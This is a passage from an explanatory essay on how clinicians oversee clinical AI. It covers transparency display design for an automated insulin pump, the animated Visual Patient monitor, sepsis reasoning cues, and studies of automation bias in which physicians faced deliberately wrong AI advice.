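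The same paper reviews experiments based on the model. In one, participants watched for threats on a simulated infantry patrol while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies. When the display showed the robot's predictions as well as its plans and reasons, participants answered questions about its reasoning and its next state more accurately, and their workload did not measurably rise. Adding the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit. Since the display contained the predictions, the questions about the robot's next state partly tested whether participants had read them.

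Another experiment is more convincing because it tested decisions. Students reviewed an agent's plans for unmanned vehicles, some of which were wrong. According to figures quoted by the National Academies, adding the agent's reasoning increased correct acceptance of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding projections and uncertainty increased correct acceptance by only 2% more but correct rejection by another 14%, so this information mainly helped people catch bad advice. In a close replication, people again performed best with the fullest display, but they took longer to decide.

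The 2018 paper also extends the model to two-way transparency, in which people convey their own goals, reasoning and expectations to the agent. For the pump, this would mean giving the nurse a quick way to correct it.

### Starting from the person's job

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, apply the same levels to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable. Level 1 covers what the system did, level 2 why it did it, and level 3 what it will do next or would do if something changed. They place goals at level 2, whereas Chen and colleagues put them at level 1, because a goal helps explain an action. They also add counterfactuals to level 3, such as what would have to change for the system to choose differently.

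The larger difference is that Chen and colleagues' model starts with the agent and lists what it could reveal, while Sanneman and Shah start with each person's job. They use Endsley's method of working from a person's goals to the decisions those goals require, and then to the information needed for each decision. They illustrate their framework with a rover exploring another planet, where an engineer monitors the rover's health and a scientist monitors its research. Both need to know which activities the rover has planned, but otherwise each gets different information. Sanneman and Shah did not test the framework on users.

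They note that people who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind, so a good answer can be short. A nurse who sees the insulin rate drop from 6 units to 4.5 wants to know why it isn't still 6, and doesn't need an explanation of the whole dosing model. They also note that a skilled user could sometimes work out level 3 from level 2, but seldom in the time available. The pump's screen should therefore show its forecast instead of leaving the nurse to calculate it.

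### The pump's screen

In the earlier example, a nurse switches off a patient's tube feed. The simplified figures are the same, with the liver raising blood sugar by 4 mmol/L an hour and the feed by 2. Insulin at 6 units an hour holds blood sugar steady at 8.0 mmol/L until the feed stops at 12:10. By 12:40 it has fallen to 7.0.

The pump has no data on feeding, so it calculates as if the fall happened because the patient had become more sensitive to insulin. It estimates that each unit now removes 1⅓ mmol/L an hour and cuts the rate to 4.5 units, which would keep the sugar steady if the estimate were right. But 4 mmol/L an hour is coming in and 4.5 is going out, so the sugar will keep falling slowly.

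A screen for the nurse might divide the information like this:

| Level | Always visible | On request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What the pump is doing | Sugar 7.0, down from 8.0 in 30 minutes, reading 1 minute old; insulin 4.5 units an hour, down from 6 at 12:40; pump is setting the rate | Earlier readings and rates; sensor checks; the pump's upper limits |
| 2. Why | Patient responding more strongly to insulin; assumes tube feed is running | The sensitivity estimate over time; other explanations and their probabilities |
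| 3. What it expects | Sugar about 7.0 at 13:40, with a range; no need for the nurse to take over expected | What the pump would do if the feed stayed off until six; what would make it hand over control |

The most useful words on this screen are "assumes tube feed is running". Everything else looks reasonable, since the pump reduced the insulin after the blood sugar fell and now forecasts a steady level. The nurse knows that the feed is off, so she or he can see from this line that the pump's assumption is wrong. A button beside the line for entering when the feed will restart would let the nurse correct the pump.

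The pump relies on many assumptions, and listing them all would make the one about feeding hard to notice. The screen should show those that often turn out to be false and that the nurse can check. The assumption about feeding meets both criteria. Because people stop noticing a line that never changes, the pump could also highlight this assumption each time it changes the rate.

The screen should also distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, which a general uncertainty marker does not do. The National Academies describe a model by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, their meaning, the forecast and whether the chosen action will work. These call for different responses. For example, the nurse can take a blood sample if the pump's blood sugar reading is uncertain. Another sample would add little if the pump cannot determine why blood sugar is falling, but the nurse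 can check the feed.

The middle column is for the nurse at the bedside. A doctor reviewing the prescription would need to see the sensitivity estimate without asking for it. How engineers trained the pump, and on which patients, can wait for a training session.

### When more information gives less awareness

An experiment in the 2018 paper on agent transparency suggests that showing more information doesn't always improve awareness, so including both columns of the table on the screen may not help. Participants guided a convoy with help from a program called RoboLeader, which suggested route changes. One group got only the suggestion. Another also got the reason, such as "Dense fog ahead". A third group got the suggestion, the reason and the time of the report behind it, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

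Giving only the reason made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. People who were also given the time did about as badly as those given no reasons. The extra couple of words were ambiguous, since "1 hour" could mean the age of the report or the distance to the fog. In a second experiment, participants also had information about both routes. Reasons then didn't help anyone much, and people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency did worse with them.

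Clinicians also have little time to look at displays. Tscholl and colleagues cite observations that anaesthetists check the patient monitor in glances of one to two seconds. In *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies*, staff spent about 5% of their time looking at the monitor, or three minutes per hour. If an intensive care nurse divided the same three minutes equally among six screens, the insulin pump would get 30 seconds. Reading a 60-word explanation would take about 15 seconds, half of that time.

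Research cited by Tscholl and colleagues found that adding information to a monitor can also make users worse at detecting unexpected changes in plain view, an effect psychologists call inattentional blindness.

Designers should therefore aim for optimal awareness, meaning the amount that leads to the best care, given the attention it takes. A nurse with maximal awareness would know everything the pump holds but less about the patient or the patient in the next bed. Asan and Choudhury (2021), in *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, report a similar argument that trust should be optimal rather than as high as possible. They reviewed 48 studies and concluded that many health care AI systems neglect clinicians' limited capacity to take in information.

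The optimum is hard to find for one device in isolation, because how much a message burdens a nurse depends on what else needs the nurse's attention. If a nurse has two patients, each with five devices, and each device displays only two notices an hour, the nurse gets 20 notices an hour, or one every three minutes. At 30 seconds each, they take up ten minutes of the hour. Sanneman and Shah distinguish the load of a single message from the total load of all messages over a period. A manufacturer can control only its own contribution to the total.

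A single event can also trigger notices from several devices. When the feed stops, the feeding pump may report the stop, the glucose sensor a fall in glucose, and the insulin pump a change of rate. One combined notice, "feed off, sugar falling, insulin reduced", would take less attention than three and would show the nurse how the changes are connected. The devices would need to exchange data and follow a common rule for which notice comes first.

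### An animated patient

Another approach is to help clinicians take in more at each glance. Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence in critical care*, say that decision support should convey essential information as quickly and with as little mental effort as possible. Tscholl, a co-author, had already developed a monitor with this aim, called Visual Patient.

Visual Patient turns 11 vital signs into an animated figure. The body pulses at the patient's heart rate and expands when blood pressure is high. The lungs move with each breath, the skin turns purple when oxygen is low, and ice crystals appear when the patient is cold. The idea came from cockpit displays that draw the terrain ahead as it would look on a clear day. The designers revised the figure with 150 anaesthesia staff until they agreed on what each element meant.

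In the first comparison of the figure with a conventional monitor, 32 anaesthesia doctors and nurses watched videos lasting 3 or 10 seconds and then recalled whether each vital sign was too low, safe or too high. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* (Gasciauskaite, Lunkiewicz and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants perceived 9 vital signs with the figure and 5 with the conventional display. They also rated their workload lower with the figure, at 60 against 76 on a standard questionnaire.

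Later studies used harder conditions. In one, 38 participants did mental arithmetic while watching. After 3 seconds they remembered 6 vital signs with the figure and 3 without it. In another, participants looked at a screen showing six patients, two of them critically ill. After 10 seconds they recalled 11 of the critical patients' vital signs with the figure and 7 without it, but after 30 seconds there was no significant difference. The figure therefore seems to help mainly during short looks, which are the kind anaesthetists take.

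The figure also works at the edge of vision, where people cannot read numbers. Participants who had to keep their eyes on another screen identified a median of 12 changes with the figure and 3 with the conventional monitor in one scenario, and 8 and 3 in another. (Tscholl and colleagues put the number of participants at 30, and Gasciauskaite and colleagues at 38.)

These tests favour the figure in one respect. Participants had to classify each vital sign as too low, safe or too high, which Visual Patient already does for them but a conventional monitor leaves them to do themselves. Sorting the values is part of the display's purpose, but the tests provide little evidence about tasks that need exact values.

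The most realistic test was a simulation of anaesthesia emergencies with 52 teams. Among teams that had not yet named the cause of the emergency, those with Visual Patient were 78% more likely to name it at any given moment than those with the standard monitor (95% confidence interval 13% to 181%). *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* reports that teams managed the crisis no worse with Visual Patient beside the standard monitor than with the standard monitor alone. The evidence that Visual Patient helps teams name the problem is therefore better than the evidence that it helps them treat it. All of these studies came from the group that invented Visual Patient.

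*Pediatric Anesthesia Providers' Perspective on the Real-Life Implementation* reports that University Hospital Zurich has used Visual Patient in its operating theatres since March 2023, always alongside the conventional numbers. Clinicians need the numbers because the version of Visual Patient that Tscholl and colleagues studied could not display trends. On such an avatar, a blood sugar falling from 8 to 5 would look normal throughout the fall.

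AlertWatch, another system that combines animated organs with data from the patient's record, has been studied in real operations. Gasciauskaite and colleagues describe a study of 26,769 patients in which ventilators gave larger breaths than recommended to 28% of those treated with AlertWatch and 37% of the others. Patients in both groups had low blood pressure for a median of one minute, although the difference between the groups was "statistically significant". The study was retrospective, and AlertWatch also issues text alerts, so the contribution of the pictures is unknown.

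Visual Patient displays the patient but not the reasoning of any AI system, so it would look the same whether the insulin pump's assumption about the feed was right or wrong. A designer could use the same technique to show the pump's assumptions, for example by drawing a figure with a feeding tube in place. A nurse who had just switched the feed off might notice the tube at a glance, though nobody seems to have tried this.

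### Eight kinds of cue for treating sepsis

The best evidence on how separate pieces of AI information affect clinical reasoning comes from Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They followed six intensive care teams in four hospitals on their morning rounds and interviewed some of the staff. They then built seven screens with different combinations of eight cues. To produce the cues, a model found the 100 most similar patients in a large American database.

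In the second part, 25 physicians in specialist training each thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients with complicated sepsis. They used one of the screens for three of the patients and no AI for the other. The decisions concerned fluids, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

| Cue | What it displayed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
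| Typical features | What the patient had in common with similar patients | No observed influence |
| Unusual features | How the patient differed from them | Made physicians look again at conflicting signs |
| Risk score | How many similar patients died or needed vasopressors | High or low scores confirmed plans; middling ones encouraged a small trial of treatment |
| Risk by plan | Whether the risk differed with the treatment | A difference decided between plausible plans; no difference made either seem acceptable |
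| How common a plan was | How often clinicians chose it for similar patients | Common plans reassured; rare ones prompted second thoughts |
| Consensus | Whether over 60% of similar patients got the same plan | Agreement decided between plans; disagreement suggested there was no single right answer |
| Mention of a plan | Any treatment named on the screen | Made physicians consider it |
| Recommendation | A plan presented as best | Adopted if it fitted their own view; otherwise usually adapted or rejected |

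Just naming a treatment had a large effect. For one patient, every screen mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these screens, 12 considered diuretics, and nine of those gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. A list of options on a pump's screen could therefore influence a nurse even if the designer meant it to be neutral.

By contrast, the unusual features cue directed physicians' attention to a conflict in the evidence but left the conclusion to them, and they sometimes went against what the model would have recommended. For one patient, it flagged a history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan had found no current disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the cue looked for further evidence and concluded that the valve disease had resolved and the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without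 AI gave that patient more than a litre of fluid.

Physicians rarely accepted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment, and when they did, it was because a surprising output had led them to a new line of reasoning. All six physicians who saw a recommendation for one particular patient accepted it, but most of those who didn't see one had reached the same view of that patient, so the six acceptances are weak evidence that the recommendation influenced anyone.

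The study did not measure whether the cues improved decisions. Only five or six physicians saw each screen for a given patient, and most screens combined several cues, so some of the effects in the table are based on only a few people's responses. What other clinicians did is also weak evidence of what works, since they may all have been wrong. How physicians react to advice that is actually unsafe is a separate question.

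The physicians wanted at most confirmation for steps that guidelines already settle. They saw more use for AI where practice varies, such as in deciding how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment. Several wanted to form their own impression before consulting the AI. This suggests that the insulin pump should avoid drawing attention to routine adjustments and show more about decisions on which experienced nurses would differ.

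### What clinicians ask for

*Be Really Careful about That* (2025) describes what clinicians wanted from a display of a deterioration score. The researchers interviewed 15 physicians and nurses about prototypes, which they revised after the first seven interviews.

Participants wanted trends, because a high score that is falling is less urgent than one that is rising. How far back the trend should go depended on the job. One participant suggested about three days for intensive care and eight hours for an emergency department. Participants also wanted the system to show how old the data were, for instance by greying out laboratory results more than a day old.

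The request to see the age of data seems to conflict with the RoboLeader experiment, where adding a time made people perform worse. The way the time was displayed may explain the difference, because "1 hour" after a warning could mean several things, whereas a grey number next to a black one is hard to misread.

Some participants asked what the model "knows". One imagined giving a patient intravenous fluid and checking the blood pressure 15 minutes later, and doubted that the score would reflect the change. Another asked how the model could know what they had done. The researchers took such questions as signs that some clinicians did not understand prediction models well. But the questions are good ones, and a line showing the latest treatment included in the score would answer them.

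Participants cared less about how the score was calculated, unless it helped them treat the patient. One pointed out that if a patient's age accounted for most of the score, nobody could do anything about it. Another wanted to study the calculation in their free time, which fits the National Academies' view that explanations are most useful away from urgent work. Participants also worried that a second colour scheme could clash with the one the patient record already uses to draw attention.

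Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, asked similar questions of eight perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during cardiac surgery. The perfusionists liked the idea of AI as a "second pair of eyes" but wanted to be free to ignore its suggestions because they might be too busy to respond. They also wanted a running list of what the surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses were doing. Such a list would support awareness of the task and the teamwork more than awareness of the AI.

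Four of them compared three ways of explaining a suggestion: a decision tree, a table of probabilities, and a description of what would have to change for a different action to be right. They preferred the tree, and one said it also helped them make their own decision. A tree has some of the advantages of the description, because its other branches show what would have led to different advice. But it is a faithful explanation only if the system works that way. For a neural network, a tree would be a simplification that might leave out the cause of a mistake.

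In the last phase, five perfusionists completed 84% of their tasks on a working prototype of the screen, and had the most trouble filtering the list of events and switching between modes. Experts had written all the "AI" suggestions, and Seelam and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. The study is therefore evidence of what a few perfusionists want, but it does not establish what would help them.

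The display that people prefer can differ from the one that helps them perform best. In the RoboLeader experiment, people reported more trust in the program with the two displays on which they performed worse. A hospital choosing between two screens for an insulin pump should therefore find out which one makes nurses more likely to notice that the pump has incorrect information about the feed, as well as which one they prefer.

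## How working with a system changes what clinicians notice

A nurse can correct the insulin pump only after noticing that something on its screen is wrong. Hospitals that use imperfect AI count on this kind of checking, because a clinician who reviews the output should catch the system's mistakes. That expectation depends on three premises:

1. The clinician has a picture of the patient that does not come from the system.
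2. The clinician compares this picture with the system's output.
3. When the two conflict, the clinician can act before the patient comes to harm.

The clinician stops a mistake only if all three premises hold for it. If each holds nine times in ten when the earlier ones do, the clinician stops about 73% of the system's mistakes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, describes the clinician in this arrangement as "the final filter" and warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers. Working with a system can also weaken each premise over time.

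### The independent picture

Nurses who used STAR took each blood sugar reading themselves. With the insulin pump, they would only read the values on a screen, and would have one less reason to go to the bedside and see how the patient looks.

Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which they call the generation effect. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who use software to draft clinical notes from conversations may therefore remember less about their patients than if they had written the notes themselves. This is a plausible extension of laboratory findings, but AHRQ does not claim that it has been observed on wards.

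Human factors researchers describe people who monitor an automated system as "out of the loop". In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) summarise the theory that these people have poorer situation awareness, and are worse at detecting errors, than people who do the work themselves.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the underlying difficulty the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a job partly because people do it unreliably, then ask the same people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. Supervising is new work, and taking over requires skills that people used to maintain by doing the job every day. For example, a nurse who hardly ever sets an insulin rate would have to set one when the pump could not manage a patient.

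A nurse whose skills have faded is less able to form an independent picture of the patient, even with all the facts. After a year without dosing insulin, a nurse may no longer be able to tell whether 9 units an hour is high for a patient with sepsis. Sujan and colleagues ask whether radiographers will keep their expertise if an AI system selects the images they see. They also point out that developers train and test many systems against human judgements, so a decline in human skill could eventually worsen the data for later systems.

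### Comparing the picture with the output

Automation bias means relying uncritically on a system, and it produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the nurse sees no alert from the pump, assumes the blood sugar is fine and does not check the trend. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's wrong advice. For example, the pump displays a request for a higher maximum infusion rate because it has misclassified the effect of an unrecorded feed as insulin resistance, and the nurse approves the request.

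Attributing an accident to "automation bias" can be as circular as attributing it to "lost situation awareness". Experiments avoid this circularity by varying the advice while keeping the cases comparable. If clinicians do worse with wrong advice than with none, the advice is responsible.

Experiments of this kind predate current AI. In a study that Sujan and colleagues cite, clinicians who were not cardiologists read electrocardiograms with and without a computer's interpretation. Correct interpretations made them more accurate, but incorrect ones reduced their accuracy from 56% to 48%. In another study, software that checks prescriptions reduced prescribing errors when it worked properly, but errors rose by about a third when it missed a problem or gave wrong advice.

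Similar mistakes have reached real patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 patients in Swedish primary care for whom an electrocardiogram machine had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was wrong in 89 of them. Doctors corrected it in 53 cases but failed to in the other 36, and 12 of those 36 patients were given anticoagulants they did not need. The records don't show how many of the 36 the doctors would have misread without the machine's diagnosis.

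Clinicians also have less reason to compare carefully when a system is nearly always right. Suppose that one in a thousand of the pump's decisions is wrong and that a nurse checks it every hour on 12-hour shifts. The nurse will encounter a wrong decision about once in 83 shifts, or roughly twice a year, and the rest of the checks will find nothing wrong. AHRQ warns that vigilance declines under these conditions. Sujan and colleagues cite a study in which 49 experienced drivers received instructions on the limits of a partly self-driving car and then used it for a 30-minute commute. By the end of a week, most were spending about 80% of the journey on their phones or reading.

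Nurses will use the time the pump saves to care for other patients, which is one of the reasons for buying it. A review that Sujan and colleagues cite found that complex tasks and heavy workloads made over-reliance more likely. Nurses are therefore least likely to make the comparison on busy shifts, when the pump is most useful.

### Acting in time

A system that compensates for a problem can hide it until little time remains. In 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 near San Francisco, and the autopilot kept correcting for the lost thrust. When the pilots disengaged it, the aircraft rolled and dived. Investigators blamed the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his over-reliance on the autopilot.

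An automated insulin pump could hide the fact that a patient's infection is getting worse. As the patient becomes more resistant to insulin, the pump raises the rate and the blood sugar stays normal. A nurse who watches only the blood sugar sees nothing wrong until the pump reaches its upper limit, by which time the patient may have been deteriorating for hours. The rising insulin rate is the early sign, so the nurse needs to see its trend as well as the blood sugar. Even a nurse who notices in time still has to take back control from the pump, which is difficult.

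### Physicians and unsafe doses in a simulated ward

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians catch unsafe advice from an AI. They set up a mock intensive care room in London with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a screen for the AI, and one of the researchers played the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians took part in 228 trials, each seeing six patients with sepsis.

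In each trial, the physician assessed the patient and chose the next hour's doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The physician saw the AI's recommendation, with four kinds of explanation, only after making this choice, and then chose the doses again. Physicians could also ask for a senior or second opinion, and they were asked whether they would stop the system if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

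The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. The advice was safe in 152 trials, and in 76 the advice was to give an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments. Every physician received safe advice in the first trial, to establish some trust. The researchers also told the physicians that the AI had done well on past records but had not been tested prospectively.

| After seeing the advice | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
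|---|---|---|
| Would stop the automatic dose | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Average gaze fixations on the AI screen | 960 | 700 |
| Average change in fluid dose | 40 ml/h | 80 ml/h |
| Average change in noradrenaline dose | 0.08 µg/kg/min | 0.01 µg/kg/min |

The abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice and 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Counting only those who stopped the dose, the rates are 83% and 29%. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about 13 would have gone ahead unless a senior colleague stepped in, and in about six of those cases the physician did not ask for a senior opinion.

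The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which matters because a physician who stopped everything would catch every unsafe dose. A third of the trials contained unsafe advice, far more than any hospital would accept. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and the physicians behaved the same way, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. They would presumably soon stop fewer of both. Some of the stops may have been reasonable disagreement, though, since the physicians' own first doses for the same patient varied widely.

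These results bear mainly on the second premise, because the experiment largely guaranteed the other two. Each physician had examined the patient and committed to a dose before seeing the advice, without time pressure. The researchers asked directly whether to stop the dose, so nobody could overlook the decision. The errors were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the stopping rate. However, intensive care physicians usually set a target such as a blood pressure and leave the hourly dose to the nurse, which may have lowered it.

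After the advice appeared, the physicians made 37% more fixations on the AI screen when that advice was unsafe, but they looked no more at the AI's explanations, the monitor, the patient or the chart. Only 19 of the 38 physicians had usable gaze recordings, and senior doctors made up 32% of this group compared with 55% of the full sample.

The extra looking suggests that physicians noticed something odd, but it doesn't show whether they understood what was wrong. They may have left the chart alone because they already knew enough about the patient to reject an absurd dose, or because they never tried to find out why the system had proposed it. Factual questions about the patient, as in SAGAT, could have distinguished these explanations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that physicians often recognise extreme advice, but it does not measure their awareness of the patient.

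Physicians could also refuse to let the AI give its dose and still move their own dose towards it. They changed their prescription in 105 of the 228 trials. Festor and colleagues calculated how far each physician moved from their first dose towards the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, which would prevent some of the harm if a senior colleague was available.

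Each physician also had one unsafe trial in which the "nurse" made up to three scripted attempts to talk them out of stopping the dose. Two junior physicians, about 5% of the group, let the dose go ahead after these attempts.

### Faulty advice in recent trials

Clinicians find more ordinary errors harder to catch. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians from nine American states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination, and chose treatments for each. On conditions that a prediction model tended to get wrong, clinicians without AI chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw the model's wrong predictions.

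That comparison with unaided clinicians is valuable because many studies compare wrong advice only with right advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes one such study, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The drop was much smaller for very experienced readers, but in both groups it includes the loss of whatever help the correct suggestions gave, so it overstates the harm compared with having no AI.

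The same caution applies to a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The groups' average scores for diagnostic reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3% respectively, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The averages appear to cover all six cases, so the difference on the three cases with errors was probably larger.

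All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped, but it did not fully protect them from being misled by the AI. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI's recommendations.

One large experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. AI suggestions raised the share of correct first-choice diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong suggestions had almost no effect on accuracy. The researchers concluded that the physicians' expertise protected them. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026, and Columbia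 DBMI's account of it, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, calls that expertise a "firewall".

However, the physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. Someone who would have got a case wrong anyway scores the same after adopting the AI's wrong answer. Lay people in the same project, who distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, had more accuracy to lose because they started at 69.7%, and wrong advice did reduce their accuracy.

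Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them than among the physicians. They labelled people deferential if their only right answers came on cases the AI also got right. But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time could easily receive the same label, because they would have about a three-in-four chance of getting every case wrong in a set of two or three AI errors. The comparison still favours experience, but it is weaker evidence of resistance to bad advice than the word "firewall" implies.

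Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments by testing whether a classifier could tell their notes from those of specialists who worked without the chatbot. The classifier did hardly better than chance, which suggests that the specialists did not copy the assessments wholesale. But a comparison of all the notes could easily miss what happened in the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

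The amount of automation bias also seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the decision, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a hospital has no single rate to apply to its own pumps.

### Less work, or different work

If AI saved clinicians enough effort, they could put that effort into checking. Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of workload and burnout, covering 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. The results depended on the type of tool.

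Software that drafts notes from conversations reduced the effort clinicians reported by 1.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.16), based on two studies. The time pressure they felt fell by a similar amount. In three studies, the odds of burnout roughly halved (odds ratio 0.47). But Gong and colleagues predict an odds ratio anywhere from 0.06 to 3.82 in a new setting, so burnout could also rise there. Neither mental demand nor time spent on documentation fell significantly. Most users had volunteered to try the software early, and enthusiasts may benefit more than colleagues who have to use it.

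The insulin pump has more in common with decision support, which had mixed or unfavourable results. In one evaluation, a model that predicts sepsis in children increased perceived workload and alert fatigue. In another, software that marks suspicious areas on prostate scans helped with diagnosis but did not reduce radiologists' workload. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for both types of tool as very low.

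AI may replace the work of producing content with the work of verifying it. This is still a hypothesis, because none of the 21 studies reviewed used a validated measure of verification burden or automation bias. The workload questionnaires also don't test what clinicians know about their patients. A doctor could report much less effort with note-writing software because the software does the tedious part, or because the doctor no longer thinks the case through while writing. These two causes would have very different effects on the doctor's ability to catch a mistake.

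### Judging before seeing the advice

One remedy is for clinicians to form their own judgement before they see the system's. This keeps their view of the patient independent and gives them something to compare with the output. Several physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis study wanted to work this way.

Xu and colleagues directly compared two orders. In half of their design, physicians made a diagnosis and then saw the AI's suggestion, and in the other half they saw the suggestion from the start. Seeing it from the start generally increased the share of deferential participants, by 19 percentage points among physicians who also got explanations from a language model. They therefore recommend that clinicians diagnose before seeing the AI's suggestion. But final accuracy did not differ between the two orders, and their measure of deference has the weakness already described.

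In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians a customised version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis of a case with the physician's. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. With conventional resources alone, they scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect treatment, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

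This trial shows that judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can have a disadvantage. But the AI was usually right, and the researchers did not insert errors. Seeing good advice early helps, so the trial doesn't show which order is safer when the advice is bad.

When physicians entered three diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The physicians' input had apparently influenced the model, so its agreement with them was weaker evidence that they were right than it seemed. Developers could prevent either side from influencing the other's first answer by having the model complete its analysis before it receives the clinician's, and showing the result only after the clinician has answered.

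Festor's physicians all committed to a dose before seeing the advice, and many still moved towards unsafe advice. Judging first seems to help people notice a conflict more than it helps them keep to their own decision. Reading the case first may not be enough even to help them notice a conflict. Jabbour's clinicians read each patient's details before seeing the predictions but did not have to record a decision, and the wrong predictions still reduced their accuracy.

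An insulin pump that adjusts itself continuously is meant to save nurses work, and they would have to redo that work if they calculated a rate before every adjustment. A hospital could instead ask for a judgement at a few fixed times. At the start of a shift, for example, the nurse could examine the patient, check the feed and write down the insulin rate they would expect before looking at the pump. This would take a couple of minutes and give the nurse regular practice in dosing. It would need testing, because nurses can quickly start filling in a number without thinking about it.

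### Hiding or flagging doubtful advice

Another approach is to withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tried this with a second group of clinicians, who saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. Accuracy partly recovered. But clinicians failed to give necessary treatment more often than they had without any AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before.

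The clinicians had all confirmed that the message meant only that the AI was withholding its view. Some may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, though the study cannot establish why they undertreated. Hiding bad advice reduced errors of commission but led to something close to errors of omission. In respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. The researchers also used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, an advantage no hospital could reproduce.

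Flagging doubtful advice can help physicians notice it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice on three contained inserted errors. One of the two conditions added ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing three other language models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

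This is a useful gain from a simple display, but the light gave physicians three further opinions on the case as well as a reminder to be careful, and the trial doesn't separate these effects. Other models may also detect errors planted by a researcher more easily than errors they would make themselves, and the light will be green if they all misread a case in the same way.

Warning clinicians about over-reliance on AI is probably not enough. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care staff, 79% of whom already agreed that over-reliance puts patients at risk. Three quarters would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% for a critically ill one. If they behave this way in practice, they will check least carefully when a patient seems stable, and an insulin error whose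 effects develop slowly could go unnoticed for some time.

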